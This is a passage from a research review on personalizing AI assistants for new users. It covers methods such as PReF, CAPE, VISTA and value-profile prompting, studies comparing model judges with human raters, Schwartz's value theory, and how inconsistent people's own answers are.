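LoRe beat the shared model by ten points in its original comparison, but did about one point worse than the shared model when another team ran the comparison. Until someone explains the difference, the ten-point gain is weak evidence. Meta Reward Modeling's gain is consistent across 20 random splits of the users, but it is only one point, and part of that comes from a newer underlying reward model. Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9 percent with the older reward model, which most of the rival methods used.

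Each new user in PRISM provides only a handful of conversations, which may be too few to personalize from. Cai and colleagues also ran a test on Reddit summaries, using the annotators' own choices instead of the length rule. Even with 50 comparisons from each new user, Meta Reward Modeling scored only 69.6 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for the shared model.

Accuracy also varied widely between users. The version with the older reward model predicted only 37.9 percent of choices correctly for the tenth of new PRISM users it served worst. Some of these low scores were probably due to chance, since each user had only a few conversations to test on. But a method that does worse than a coin toss for some users could steer the assistant away from what they want.

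The best evidence from real users is a small study of PReF. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers each choose between two replies to 30 requests. The first 15 choices set each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a version of it adapted to them, without knowing that the procedure had changed. They preferred the adapted version 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. PReF's shared parts came entirely from simulated users, so it is impressive that they worked on real people.

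However, the study compared the adapted replies only with GPT-4o's usual ones, not with replies adapted to the average volunteer. If most volunteers liked more detail than GPT-4o normally gives, for example, adding detail for everyone would also have won most comparisons. Part of the 67 percent could therefore reflect a general improvement rather than personalization.

### Five questions with CAPE

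*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a more recent system for which the comparison with an average user is available. CAPE, called Pep in earlier drafts, asks users directly about some preferences, such as how much they want a conversational tone on a scale from 1 to 5, and uses earlier users' profiles to infer the rest.

For each problem, CAPE works with 15 criteria. It predicts the user's preference on criterion c from the answers so far:

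v_c = β_c · z + noise

The list z has two numbers for each of the other 14 criteria, one for whether the user has answered and one for the answer. CAPE learns the weights β_c, and how uncertain they are, from the complete profiles of earlier users, so every prediction comes with a variance. Each criterion has 29 weights, including an intercept, and the whole model has about 12,000 across roughly 400 criteria, while the language models it was compared with have 8 billion.

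The procedure for a new user is short:

1. CAPE starts from what earlier users wanted.
2. It picks either the question expected to reduce the uncertainty about the other criteria most, or the one whose answer is hardest to predict. The researchers chose the rule for each subject on validation data, and in two subjects added some randomness.
3. It updates all its predictions by Bayes' rule after the answer, then returns to step 2 until it has asked five questions.
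4. It passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply.

In an example from the paper, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks each user about conversational tone. The first user wants as much of it as possible, and CAPE asks about humor next. The second wants none, so CAPE asks about formal definitions instead. After five questions, CAPE has found all three of each user's preferences. A language model trained by reinforcement learning asks the second user the same five questions as the first, and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

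Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four subjects from *PrefDisco*, with 100 problems per subject and 50 simulated users per problem. They kept a fifth of the problems for testing. They also removed criteria that came up in many problems, so users cared about only two to four criteria on average. The table below uses *PrefDisco*'s scale, from 0 for a generic reply to 100 for one based on the user's complete profile.

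| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM, trained for general dialogue | 5 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

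### The average user is hard to beat

CAPE has the highest score in every subject and averages 80.8. Reinforcement learning, the comparison emphasized in the paper's abstract, averages 68.5. The population average, which gives GPT-4.1 the typical preferences of earlier users without asking the new user any questions, scores 75.5. It beats reinforcement learning in three of the four subjects, although in medicine the difference is within the variation between training checkpoints. CAPE's five questions add 4 to 6 points to the population average, which closes about a fifth of the gap to a perfect profile.

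Most of the benefit in this test therefore comes from knowing what people usually want. A developer could get that benefit by changing the assistant's default reply, without interviewing users. Whether the extra 5 points justify asking five questions depends on the task. Few people would answer five questions before a quick factual query, but more might before a long course of study.

The comparison also explains some of CAPE's more striking results. In social reasoning and common sense, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But that model also scored well below the population average, which needs no questions. Its low score shows that it had learned poorly and is little evidence of how valuable CAPE's one question was.

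Reinforcement learning is difficult here because the model asks five questions but receives only a single score for the final reply, which doesn't show which questions helped. Five questions can be chosen and ordered from 15 in 360,360 ways. In mathematics, the model ended up asking everybody the same fixed list. CAPE instead learns from profiles that state each earlier user's preference on every criterion that matters to them, so it doesn't have to infer from the score which questions helped.

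The prompted model had a different disadvantage, because it had no access to what earlier users wanted. It was instructed to report only preferences for which it had evidence, and GPT-4.1 used neutral defaults for the rest. A fairer baseline would combine the prompted model's answers with the population average and use a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B.

Bose and colleagues also tested which parts of CAPE matter. Without the learned links between preferences, extra questions barely improved on the population average. This is expected when a user cares about three of 15 criteria, because five random questions then cover only one of the three on average. With the links, random questions closed 21 percent of the remaining gap and adaptive ones closed 24 percent. Five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones.

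The advantage of adaptive questions almost disappears in the judge's scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, random questions scored 0.01 below the best adaptive rule in every subject, which is no more than the variation between repeated trials. The choice of question mattered more for films, partly because users couldn't rate films they hadn't seen. CAPE's simulated users, by contrast, can always give a rating or say they have no preference.

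### What simulated users leave out

Real users can misread a question, contradict themselves or change their minds, and Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not test this. Their simulated users answer from a written list of preferences. In one variant, the simulated user went along with a model's made-up claims about what the user had said earlier.

A more basic problem is that CAPE learned from profiles written by language models. It depends on links between preferences, such as the link between disliking a conversational tone and wanting formal definitions. The links it learned may reflect how language models combine preferences, and real people may be less predictable. If so, one answer would reveal less about the others, and CAPE would need to ask more questions.

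Simulated users may also be too much alike. Zollo and colleagues described 1,000 personas to a reward model and had it choose among eight replies for each. One reply won a majority of the votes on close to 90 percent of the requests, compared with only about half when users were built from weighted sums of reward models. *PrefDisco* builds its users differently, but it also starts from personas. If its users agree more than real people do, the population average looks better in CAPE's table than it would in practice, and questions could help real people more than the table suggests. Links that are too regular have the opposite effect, making questions look more useful than they are, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

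CAPE also benefits from drawing its questions from the same list of criteria that defines the users' preferences and the judge's scoring guide, because that list can't omit a kind of preference that matters. The sign-up answers in Jin and colleagues' experiment had the same advantage. An assistant in ordinary use would have to write its own list.

### Can a language model judge personalization?

GPT-4.1 helped build the test used in these experiments, and it both writes and scores CAPE's replies. Bose and colleagues cite *PrefDisco*'s human evaluation in support of its simulated users and its judge. But that evaluation, as Li and colleagues describe it, covers only whether an attribute is relevant to a problem. Three graduate students each labeled 400 attributes and reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

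Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared model judges with people more directly. They took facts and preferences from real conversations, had people select the ones relevant to a new request, and gave these to five language models. Three raters then compared each personalized reply with a generic one. The raters found 54.6 percent of the personalized replies no better than the generic ones. On average, they rated replies from the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only slightly above neutral.

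All five models rated the personalized replies higher than the human raters did. The best correlation between a model's ratings and the human ones was about 0.37, while the human raters' correlation with each other was only 0.33, so part of the disagreement is a matter of taste. But differences in taste can't explain why every model rated the replies too highly. The raters were also judging on behalf of strangers, and the people in the conversations might have rated the replies differently.

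Some judges give higher scores to replies that only appear personalized. Several of the openly available models in Zhang and colleagues' study favored replies that mentioned the user explicitly, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", while the human raters were indifferent. The effect was more extreme in *APM* (2026), where a judge's score for personalization rose by 369 percent when the researchers told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. Giving the judge a user profile reduced the effect but did not remove it. *PrefDisco* and CAPE are less exposed to this problem because their judge checks each criterion separately against a stated level.

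Other studies report high agreement between models and people. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model judge using a scoring guide for each user preferred the same reply as human raters in 97.5 percent of 2,830 pairs. These were easy choices, since people rated the better replies 0.97 out of 1 on average and the worse ones 0.12. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of student raters on 90 percent of 419 pairs. The students saw the same user profile as the judge, so both were checking replies against a description of the user.

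The results are much worse when real users judge the output. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked users what they thought of research reports written for them. Four model judges tried to predict which aspects would satisfy them, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer. A language model can apparently check quite reliably whether a reply matches a written profile, which is what CAPE's scores measure, but it can't yet be trusted to tell whether the person behind the profile will like the reply.

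A direct test would show volunteers two replies, one fitted to their own answers and one fitted to the average user, without telling them which is which. The PReF volunteer study could be adapted to do this, but it would also need to be larger, because the added benefit of fitting replies to the individual may be small. If people preferred the reply fitted to them 55 percent of the time, a study would need almost 800 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. The PReF study had 420 comparisons, which were not fully independent because each volunteer made 15 of them.

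## Can a few answers reveal what a person values?

PReF and CAPE learn what style of answer a user likes. This does little to help the person with the frail parent and the job offer in a distant city, who needs advice that fits their values. An assistant could ask about those values directly. If the same priorities affect many of a person's decisions, a few answers could stay useful long after the first conversation.

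An assistant could use those answers to predict how the user would respond to other survey questions, to write advice that reflects the user's priorities, or to give advice the user would still agree with after thinking it over. Researchers have tested prediction on thousands of real survey answers. To test whether a model's text expresses a person's values, they have mostly had another model judge it. They have hardly begun to test whether people agree with the advice on reflection.

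### Schwartz's circle

Much of this work relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, lists ten values in four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
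| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |

The ten values form a circle. Neighboring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, are compatible, so one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, someone who leaves a steady job to travel gains stimulation but gives up security. Each value blends into its neighbors, so researchers can divide the circle as finely as they like. A newer version of the theory has 19 values. It splits benevolence, for example, into caring and dependability.

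The circle is useful when an assistant knows little about a new user because it shows which values go together. Religiosity usually correlates most strongly with tradition, and the correlation falls steadily in both directions around the circle to hedonism. A new user who cares a lot about tradition therefore probably cares about conformity too, and less about pleasure. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) found the 19 values in the order the theory predicts among 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the questionnaire also measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

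A person's values can vary between situations and over time. Schwartz notes that priorities at work or with family can differ from a person's general ones. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief conversations with each of three commercial language models temporarily shifted the values people reported toward openness to change and self-enhancement.

Some AI researchers use "value" more loosely. The seven values in *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) include creativity, fluency and factuality, although these are preferences about responses.

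### What a short questionnaire loses

Many people have never put their values into words, so Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire has them compare themselves with descriptions of other people. For example, the item "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average from their ratings. Someone who averages 4.5 and rates tradition 5 scores +0.5 for tradition. Someone who averages 3 and rates it 4 scores +1, so tradition ranks higher among that person's priorities despite the lower rating.

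Schwartz compares several lengths of the questionnaire. The times below cover 90 percent of respondents. Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items for the same value agree and has a maximum of 1.

| Items | Values measured | Time | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 2–5 minutes | 0.57 |
| 40 | 10 | 4–8 minutes | 0.64 |
| 57 | 10 | 4–8 minutes | 0.77 |
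| 57 | 19 | 4–8 minutes | 0.72 |

A standard formula links reliability to the number of items k and the average correlation r between them:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The 21-item version has about two items per value, so a reliability of 0.57 implies that r, which is also the reliability of a single item, is about 0.4. This is the weight one answer should get in the shrinkage formula for reply length. If people rate tradition 3.5 on average and a new user rates it 6, the best estimate for that user is 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4.5. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take six items per value, or 60 items for all ten values.

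This calculation may be too pessimistic. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, which used the 21-item version, says the two- and three-item scales were not expected to be very consistent, because each value is broad. For example, a person's answers to two items about different aspects of security can differ and still both be informative.

Short versions also separate neighboring values poorly. Schwartz and Cieciuch report that the 21-item version separates only seven of the ten values, and Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz describe the same weakness in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*. Using a different statistical method, Schwartz did find all ten values in 79 percent of the samples that had taken the 21-item version, but those samples were unusually large and came from relatively developed countries, which makes the values easier to separate. For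 an assistant, confusing two neighbors such as conformity and tradition is probably a small mistake, since both usually lead to similar choices, but confusing security with stimulation would matter much more.

In *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, published in 2016, Sandy, Gosling and colleagues describe even shorter questionnaires, with 10 and 20 items. They chose the items using data from 38,049 people and checked them on another 29,143. Both versions reproduced the 40-item questionnaire's pattern of correlations with other measures. That suits research on large groups, where errors in individual answers average out. But an assistant needs the right profile for one person, and the 10-item version gives it only one answer per value.

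### How VISTA works

Questionnaires like these ask everyone the same things. In *VISTA*, Xu and colleagues instead choose the questions for each person and stop when further answers would add little. Their main data come from the World Values Survey, and they do not use Schwartz's items. In the survey data, 5,652 people in the United States and Britain each responded to about 130 statements on subjects such as religion, politics, immigration and science. Xu and colleagues turned nearly all of these into choices between two opposing statements. They trained the system on 3,956 people and tested it on 848 others.

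VISTA takes three steps to get from a person's answers to a personalized model:

1. An encoder converts the text of each chosen statement into numbers, combines them, and estimates the person's 32 latent factors. It also estimates how uncertain each factor is.
2. The system adjusts the estimate in 100 small steps to fit the person's answers better, with a penalty for moving far from where it began.
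3. Another network, called a hypernetwork, turns the 32 factors into a steering vector. The system adds this vector to the internal activations of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, at one layer and at every position in the text.

The language model's weights are the same for every user. The added vector has a fixed length, and only its direction differs between users.

The encoder learns to produce factors that predict answers it has not seen, and a penalty keeps its estimates close to the population average when the evidence is weak. Such a model can end up predicting the most common answer for every user. To discourage this, Xu and colleagues created a fictional counterpart for each user, who gives the opposite answer to every two-sided question, and trained the encoder to assign the pair opposite factors.

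To choose a question, the system draws 64 possible versions of the user that are consistent with the answers so far. It looks for a question whose answer would help predict the answers to a set of target questions. Suppose half of the versions would call religion important. If most of those versions distrust science and most of the others trust it, the religion question helps predict the answer about science and gets a high score. If trust in science is equally common in both halves, the religion question gets no credit for that target. The decision tree for films chose its questions on the same principle.

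VISTA stops asking questions when the best remaining one scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. For example, if that fraction were 20 percent and the first question scored 0.10 bits, the interview would end once every remaining question scored below 0.02 bits. Xu and colleagues chose the fraction using a separate group of respondents.

They compared this with computerized adaptive testing, the standard method for questionnaires that adjust to the respondent. It places each person on a single scale θ and models the chance of a "yes" as

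P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where b is the point on the scale at which people are evenly split and a is how sharply the question separates those above it from those below. The most informative question has a large a and a b close to the current estimate of θ. The test ends when the standard error of θ falls below a limit, usually 0.30. This suits an exam that measures one ability. Values differ in several directions at once, so a test can locate someone precisely on one scale and still predict many of their answers badly.

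### What "94 percent of the gain" means

Xu and colleagues report that VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 World Values Survey questions. This gave 94 percent of the improvement in predicting a person's other answers that the system gets from that person's full set of responses. So about eight questions were almost as useful as the whole questionnaire, but this doesn't show how useful the whole questionnaire was.

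Another of their results suggests how large the full gain is. At its best stopping point, adaptive testing kept 42.2 percent of the gain, while VISTA kept 93.5 percent, and VISTA's accuracy was 1.65 percentage points higher. If both shares are measured from the same starting accuracy, the difference between them, 51.3 percent of the gain, equals 1.65 points, so the full gain is about 3.2 points.

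| Questions asked | Share of the full gain | Estimated improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 70.1% | 2.3 points |
| 8.1 (average at stopping) | 93.5% | 3.0 points |
| 131 | 100% | 3.2 points |

With eight questions, the steered model therefore got about three more answers right in every hundred. Asking ten questions instead brought no significant improvement. Adaptive testing with the usual limit of 0.30 stopped after 6.7 questions and kept only 31.2 percent of the gain.

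One or two answers can reveal a lot about a person's values because many of the survey's topics are related. VISTA steers the model mainly along a line from religious traditionalism, including opposition to immigration and some distrust of science, to the opposite views. A single answer about religion may place a person roughly on that line. The result probably depends as much on the survey as on the method, since a system can't use answers on one topic to predict answers on an unrelated one.

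A separate experiment measured accuracy when the system had all of a person's roughly 130 answers. The steered model predicted 64.9 percent of held-out answers correctly with the person's own profile, 63.3 percent with an average person's profile and 62.6 percent with somebody else's. On questions that divided people more evenly, it predicted 55.5 percent correctly with the person's own profile and 51.9 percent with either of the others.

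The steered model predicted 64.9 percent of the held-out answers correctly. Always choosing the most common answer among earlier respondents would have been right 73 percent of the time.

The problem is mostly in the steering. When Xu and colleagues predicted answers directly from the 32 factors, without a language model, accuracy was 78.9 percent with the person's own factors and 72.7 percent without any information about the person. On the more divisive questions, the improvement was 12.3 points. LoRe and PAL, which the paper also tested on this survey, improved accuracy by somewhat less. The answers contain a good deal of information about the individual, but most of it did not affect the language model's choices. A larger or newer model might use it better.

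Xu and colleagues used PrimeX, a collection of 858 Americans' opinions, to test whether a profile works on a different questionnaire. They kept the encoder they had trained on the World Values Survey and gave it each person's answers to 18 questions about the nature of the world, such as whether it is safe or dangerous. They retrained the hypernetwork on other PrimeX respondents. The steered model predicted 63.3 percent of answers correctly, compared with 60.9 percent for the average profile. Always giving the most common answer would have been correct about 62 percent of the time.

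The interview was also less efficient on PrimeX. VISTA achieved 62.5 percent of the gain before stopping after about a quarter of the 33 available questions. Adaptive testing achieved 58.3 percent with nearly ten questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and adaptive testing was ahead after three questions.

These interviews all replayed stored answers, so the system could choose only questions the respondent had already answered. A new user might skip a question about religion or answer it differently when an assistant asks.

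### Profiles that a user can read

A user could read and correct one of the written value profiles that Sorensen and colleagues generate from past ratings, but can't check a list of 32 numbers.

To measure how much such a description leaves out, the researchers compare how far it reduces the error in predicting the person's other ratings with how far the original ratings do:

share kept = (improvement from the description) / (improvement from the original ratings)

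On their four largest datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the gain. Like VISTA's 94 percent, which is also a share of a gain, this figure doesn't show how accurate the predictions were. The descriptions also require past ratings, though Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the system could ask the person about their values instead.

Words can also be less precise than numbers. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, exact numbers defined 23 simulated users' tastes for spicy and vegetarian food. VISTA had only the users' choices, but its recommendations suited them better than those of a model given an accurate description of each user's tastes in words. When the description also included the exact numbers, the two did equally well. A description such as "somewhat prefers plant-based dishes" leaves out how much spice the user would give up for a vegetarian meal.

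### Writing advice that expresses a value

Predicting which statement a person would choose is easier than writing something that reflects their view. Xu and colleagues tested the writing task on PrimeX by having the steered model write short opinions and another model judge which side each one took. Using the person's own profile instead of the average one raised agreement with their survey answers by only 1.2 points. When a person held the minority view, their profile moved the text to their side in 8.1 percent of cases and away from it in 5.7 percent.

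Putting the profile in the prompt had a different problem. The model recited the person's general beliefs in 77.6 percent of the texts, even where they had nothing to do with the question. It did this in 0.9 percent of the steered texts.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) study advice from language models in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They start with complete profiles from the 57-item questionnaire, so their experiment shows what a model can do when given a detailed profile of a person's values, not how quickly it can learn them. From 959 Americans, they chose 152 with very different profiles, eight for each of the 19 values. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas that set two values against each other. In one, a festival organizer must decide whether to allow a water-sports show beside a recovering seagrass bed. The main evaluation used 132 dilemmas held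 out from training.

The method gives the model only the values that matter most to this person in this dilemma. A classifier rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies the rating by the person's score for that value. Here is how it might work for the job in the distant city, with invented numbers:

| Value | Relevance | User's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose one's actions | 1 | +1.1 | 1.10 |
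| Personal security | 0.5 | +0.9 | 0.45 |
| Caring | 1 | +0.4 | 0.40 |
| Achievement | 1 | −0.6 | −0.60 |

The system instructs the model to prioritize the two values with the highest products, in this case freedom and security. It also names up to two relevant values that matter less to the person, here achievement. Caring's product is slightly too low for it to be prioritized, so the advice might include little about the frail parent, even though family matters more to this user than most things.

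Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared this targeted prompt with three baselines: no information about the user, demographic details (age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity), and the full profile of 19 values. They also tried changing the model itself, either by adding a steering vector for each target value or by using LoRA to train small add-on networks, each to favor replies that express one value.

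GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The fit in the table is the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's own priorities, across only the values relevant to the dilemma. A fit of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and a fit around 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4o rated the logic of each reply from 1 to 5.

| Method | Fit with the person's values | Logic |
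|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering vectors and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference. Choosing the relevant values worked better than supplying all 19, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit to the focus on the dilemma at hand. But their follow-up test suggests that the list of low priorities was the important part. When they removed it, the fit of the prompt with only the relevant values fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with all 19. Knowing a person's low priorities seems to help the model at least as much as knowing their high ones.

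The methods worked least well for people who put self-enhancement first. For those whose top value was power over others, the best method raised the fit from −0.04 to 0.41, compared with 0.24 to 0.61 for those who cared most about nature. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models are cautious and prosocial by default, so they more readily recommend protecting the seagrass than making the choice that brings status or money. Users with uncommon tastes pose a similar problem, but here the bias comes from the model's training, and more data about the user would not remove it.

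Human readers noticed a much smaller change than the fit scores suggest. When 51 people rated replies, the target values scored 4.44 out of 6 in ordinary replies and 4.62 in replies written with the targeted prompt. That prompt was the weakest value-targeted method in the table, so readers might have noticed a larger change with LoRA. The model's ratings correlated with the readers' at 0.48, so the model was a reasonable but imprecise judge.

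These profiles came from 57 items, which take most people four to eight minutes to answer. That is a lot to ask before a first reply. A ten-item profile would contain more errors, and choosing only two values from it could magnify them. In the example above, if security had scored slightly lower, caring would have been chosen instead, and the advice might have been reversed.

An assistant may not need a profile of a user's values at the start. Poole and Jahanbakhsh looked at 10,000 opening messages from chatbot users. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a clear conflict between values. Conflicts can also come up later in a conversation or in other kinds of request, so 23 is a low estimate. Even so, asking about values when a conflict comes up would make more sense than interviewing every new user.

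### Would the person stand by the advice?

A model can express someone's values faithfully and still recommend something they would reject. Two parents may both put family first, but one turns down a promotion to spend more time with the children, while the other accepts it because the extra money will support them. A profile that lists "family" is not enough to determine which advice to give. Xu and colleagues also point out that links between values and behavior are modest, and that general moral values predict everyday behavior less well than values tied to the situation.

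Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to address this question. They told raters to ignore whether they agreed with the advice, because agreement would mix up a reply's values with its other qualities. This helps isolate the values a reply expresses, but the ratings can't show whether anyone would want the advice.

People's sense that a system understands them is weak evidence too. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people exchange messages with a chatbot for a month. A language model then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to the 57-item questionnaire. Its predictions matched the real answers only moderately, and it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yet after a two-hour interview in which they saw the system's account of their values, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

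Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, come closest to testing whether people want advice that fits their values. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain the 21-item questionnaire and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or stay home and prepare for a presentation. For each dilemma, the researchers looked up which of the two competing values the participant had scored higher, and took the option linked to that value as the one the participant's values favored. Three AI advisors then replied:

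- One recommended the favored option and gave reasons based on the participant's higher-scoring value.
- One recommended the favored option but based its reasons on the competing value.
- One based its reasons on the participant's higher-scoring value but recommended the other option.

Participants most often chose the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40 percent of the choices, about eight percentage points more than the advisor that matched them on both and ten more than the one that matched only on the decision. If people simply wanted advice that matched their profile, the advisor that matched on both should have been the clear favorite.

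One explanation is that people want an advisor who cares about the same things but shows them an option they might have overlooked. Another is that the option their profile favored wasn't the one they wanted. Park and colleagues inferred the favored option from the questionnaire and did not treat it as a prediction of what the participant would choose. Someone who scores achievement slightly above benevolence may still want to go to the friend's party, in which case the "opposite" advisor gave the advice they wanted. With only about two questionnaire items per value, some of the rankings must also have been wrong.

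The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisors for new tasks. The balance shifted 12.9 percentage points toward the advisor that matched them fully and away from the one that matched only their reasons, though neither was consistently ahead. A person who only wants to hear an argument can ignore its conclusion, but the conclusion matters more if the advisor will write a message or act on it.

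Park and colleagues measured which advisor people would like to ask, not whether they would agree with its advice later. The dilemmas were not the participants' own, and nobody had to live with the outcome. To test whether people endorse advice on reflection, researchers would need to advise them on real decisions, let them hear the best case for the alternative, and ask them again after some time. They would also need to compare this advice with advice based on an average profile, much of which might seem just as good. Even then, the results would not show whether an assistant should match its advice to a person's values at all.

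Participants also became more reluctant to accept any advisor as its role grew. They rejected all three 12 percent of the time when they imagined consulting one, and 38 percent of the time when it would act on their behalf, even though every advisor matched their profile in its reasons, its decision or both.

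## How far can a new user's answers be trusted?

Most of the methods so far treat a user's answers as accurate. But people click the wrong button, misread questions and answer differently from one day to the next. Some have no settled opinion on the question. Others describe the person they would like to be, or give whatever answer they think will get them better service. Repeating a question can expose a careless click, but someone who gives a flattering answer once will probably give it again.

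### Rating the same thing twice

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) describes a film recommender run by email. Users received a list of 500 titles and scored the ones they had seen from 1 to 10. Six weeks later, the researchers asked 100 early users to rate the same list again, and 22 did. Three of them sent back exactly the same scores as before, evidently copied, so the researchers left them out. For the other 19, the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.83.

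This figure limits how accurate any predictor can be. If each rating is the person's real opinion plus a random error, the correlation between two ratings of the same films is the share of the variation that comes from real opinion, here 83 percent. Even a system that knew everyone's real opinions would be predicting ratings that contain errors, so its predictions could correlate with those ratings at no more than √0.83, or 0.91. Hill and colleagues' method reached 0.62, so inconsistent users were not yet its main obstacle.

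The ceiling is a rough estimate, because it comes from only 19 volunteers. Some may have remembered their earlier scores, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Others may have changed their minds about a film, which isn't an error.

When people rate the same films more than once, the root mean square difference between their ratings can be about 0.56 to 0.82 stars. If both ratings are equally noisy, the error in a single one is this difference divided by √2, or 0.39 to 0.58 stars. No predictor can do better than that on average, and *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* calls such a limit the "magic barrier". In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated film trailers several times, and only 35 percent of them always gave a trailer the same score. According to the paper, the order of two competing recommenders could reverse if users rated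 everything again.

People are also inconsistent when they judge replies from language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between pairs of replies, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If a person picks the "wrong" reply with the same probability e each time, the two choices agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 68 percent then implies that e is 20 percent, so no method could predict more than 80 percent of such choices. Ten people are too few to estimate e precisely, but errors of this size would help explain why methods that do well on simulated users gain so little on real ones.

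### What an unreliable answer is worth

Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that a user wants a recommendation or a list of options, and asks which. If the answer is always right, it settles the matter. If 15 percent of answers are random flips, Bayes' rule gives

P(wants a recommendation | yes) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

The answer moves the belief by 35 percentage points, whereas a fully reliable answer would move it by 50. The loss of information is proportionally larger, because 0.61 bits of uncertainty remain, so the answer provides 0.39 bits instead of 1.

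| | No errors | 15% of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after one yes | 100% | 85% |
| Belief after two yeses | 100% | 97% |
| Belief after a yes and a no | Cannot happen | 50% |
| Information from the first answer | 1 bit | 0.39 bits |

Most questions are less direct. Suppose 80 percent of one type of user and 30 percent of another would truthfully say yes, and a new user is equally likely to be either type. An error-free yes raises the probability that the user is the first type from 50 to 73 percent. If 15 percent of answers are flipped, a yes raises it only to 66 percent.

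A system that ignores the possibility of mistaken answers can do more harm than one that learns slowly. If it treats one answer as certain, it sets the probability of the alternative to zero. Bayes' rule can never raise that probability again, so no number of later answers could correct a wrong click.

### Moral answers change too

A person might be careless about films and still have firm views on moral questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, shuffling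 the order of the patients and their features to make the pairs harder to recognize.

The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person made their more common choice, so the minimum is 50 percent. Stability was about 99 percent for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and between 86 and 88 percent for the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the analysis were perfectly stable on all six pairs. A smaller study of 19 participants found 90 percent stability on its one truly controversial pair.

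Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that answers were less stable when the model scored the two patients nearly equally. A person who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time without having changed their principles, though the choice still matters a great deal to the patients.

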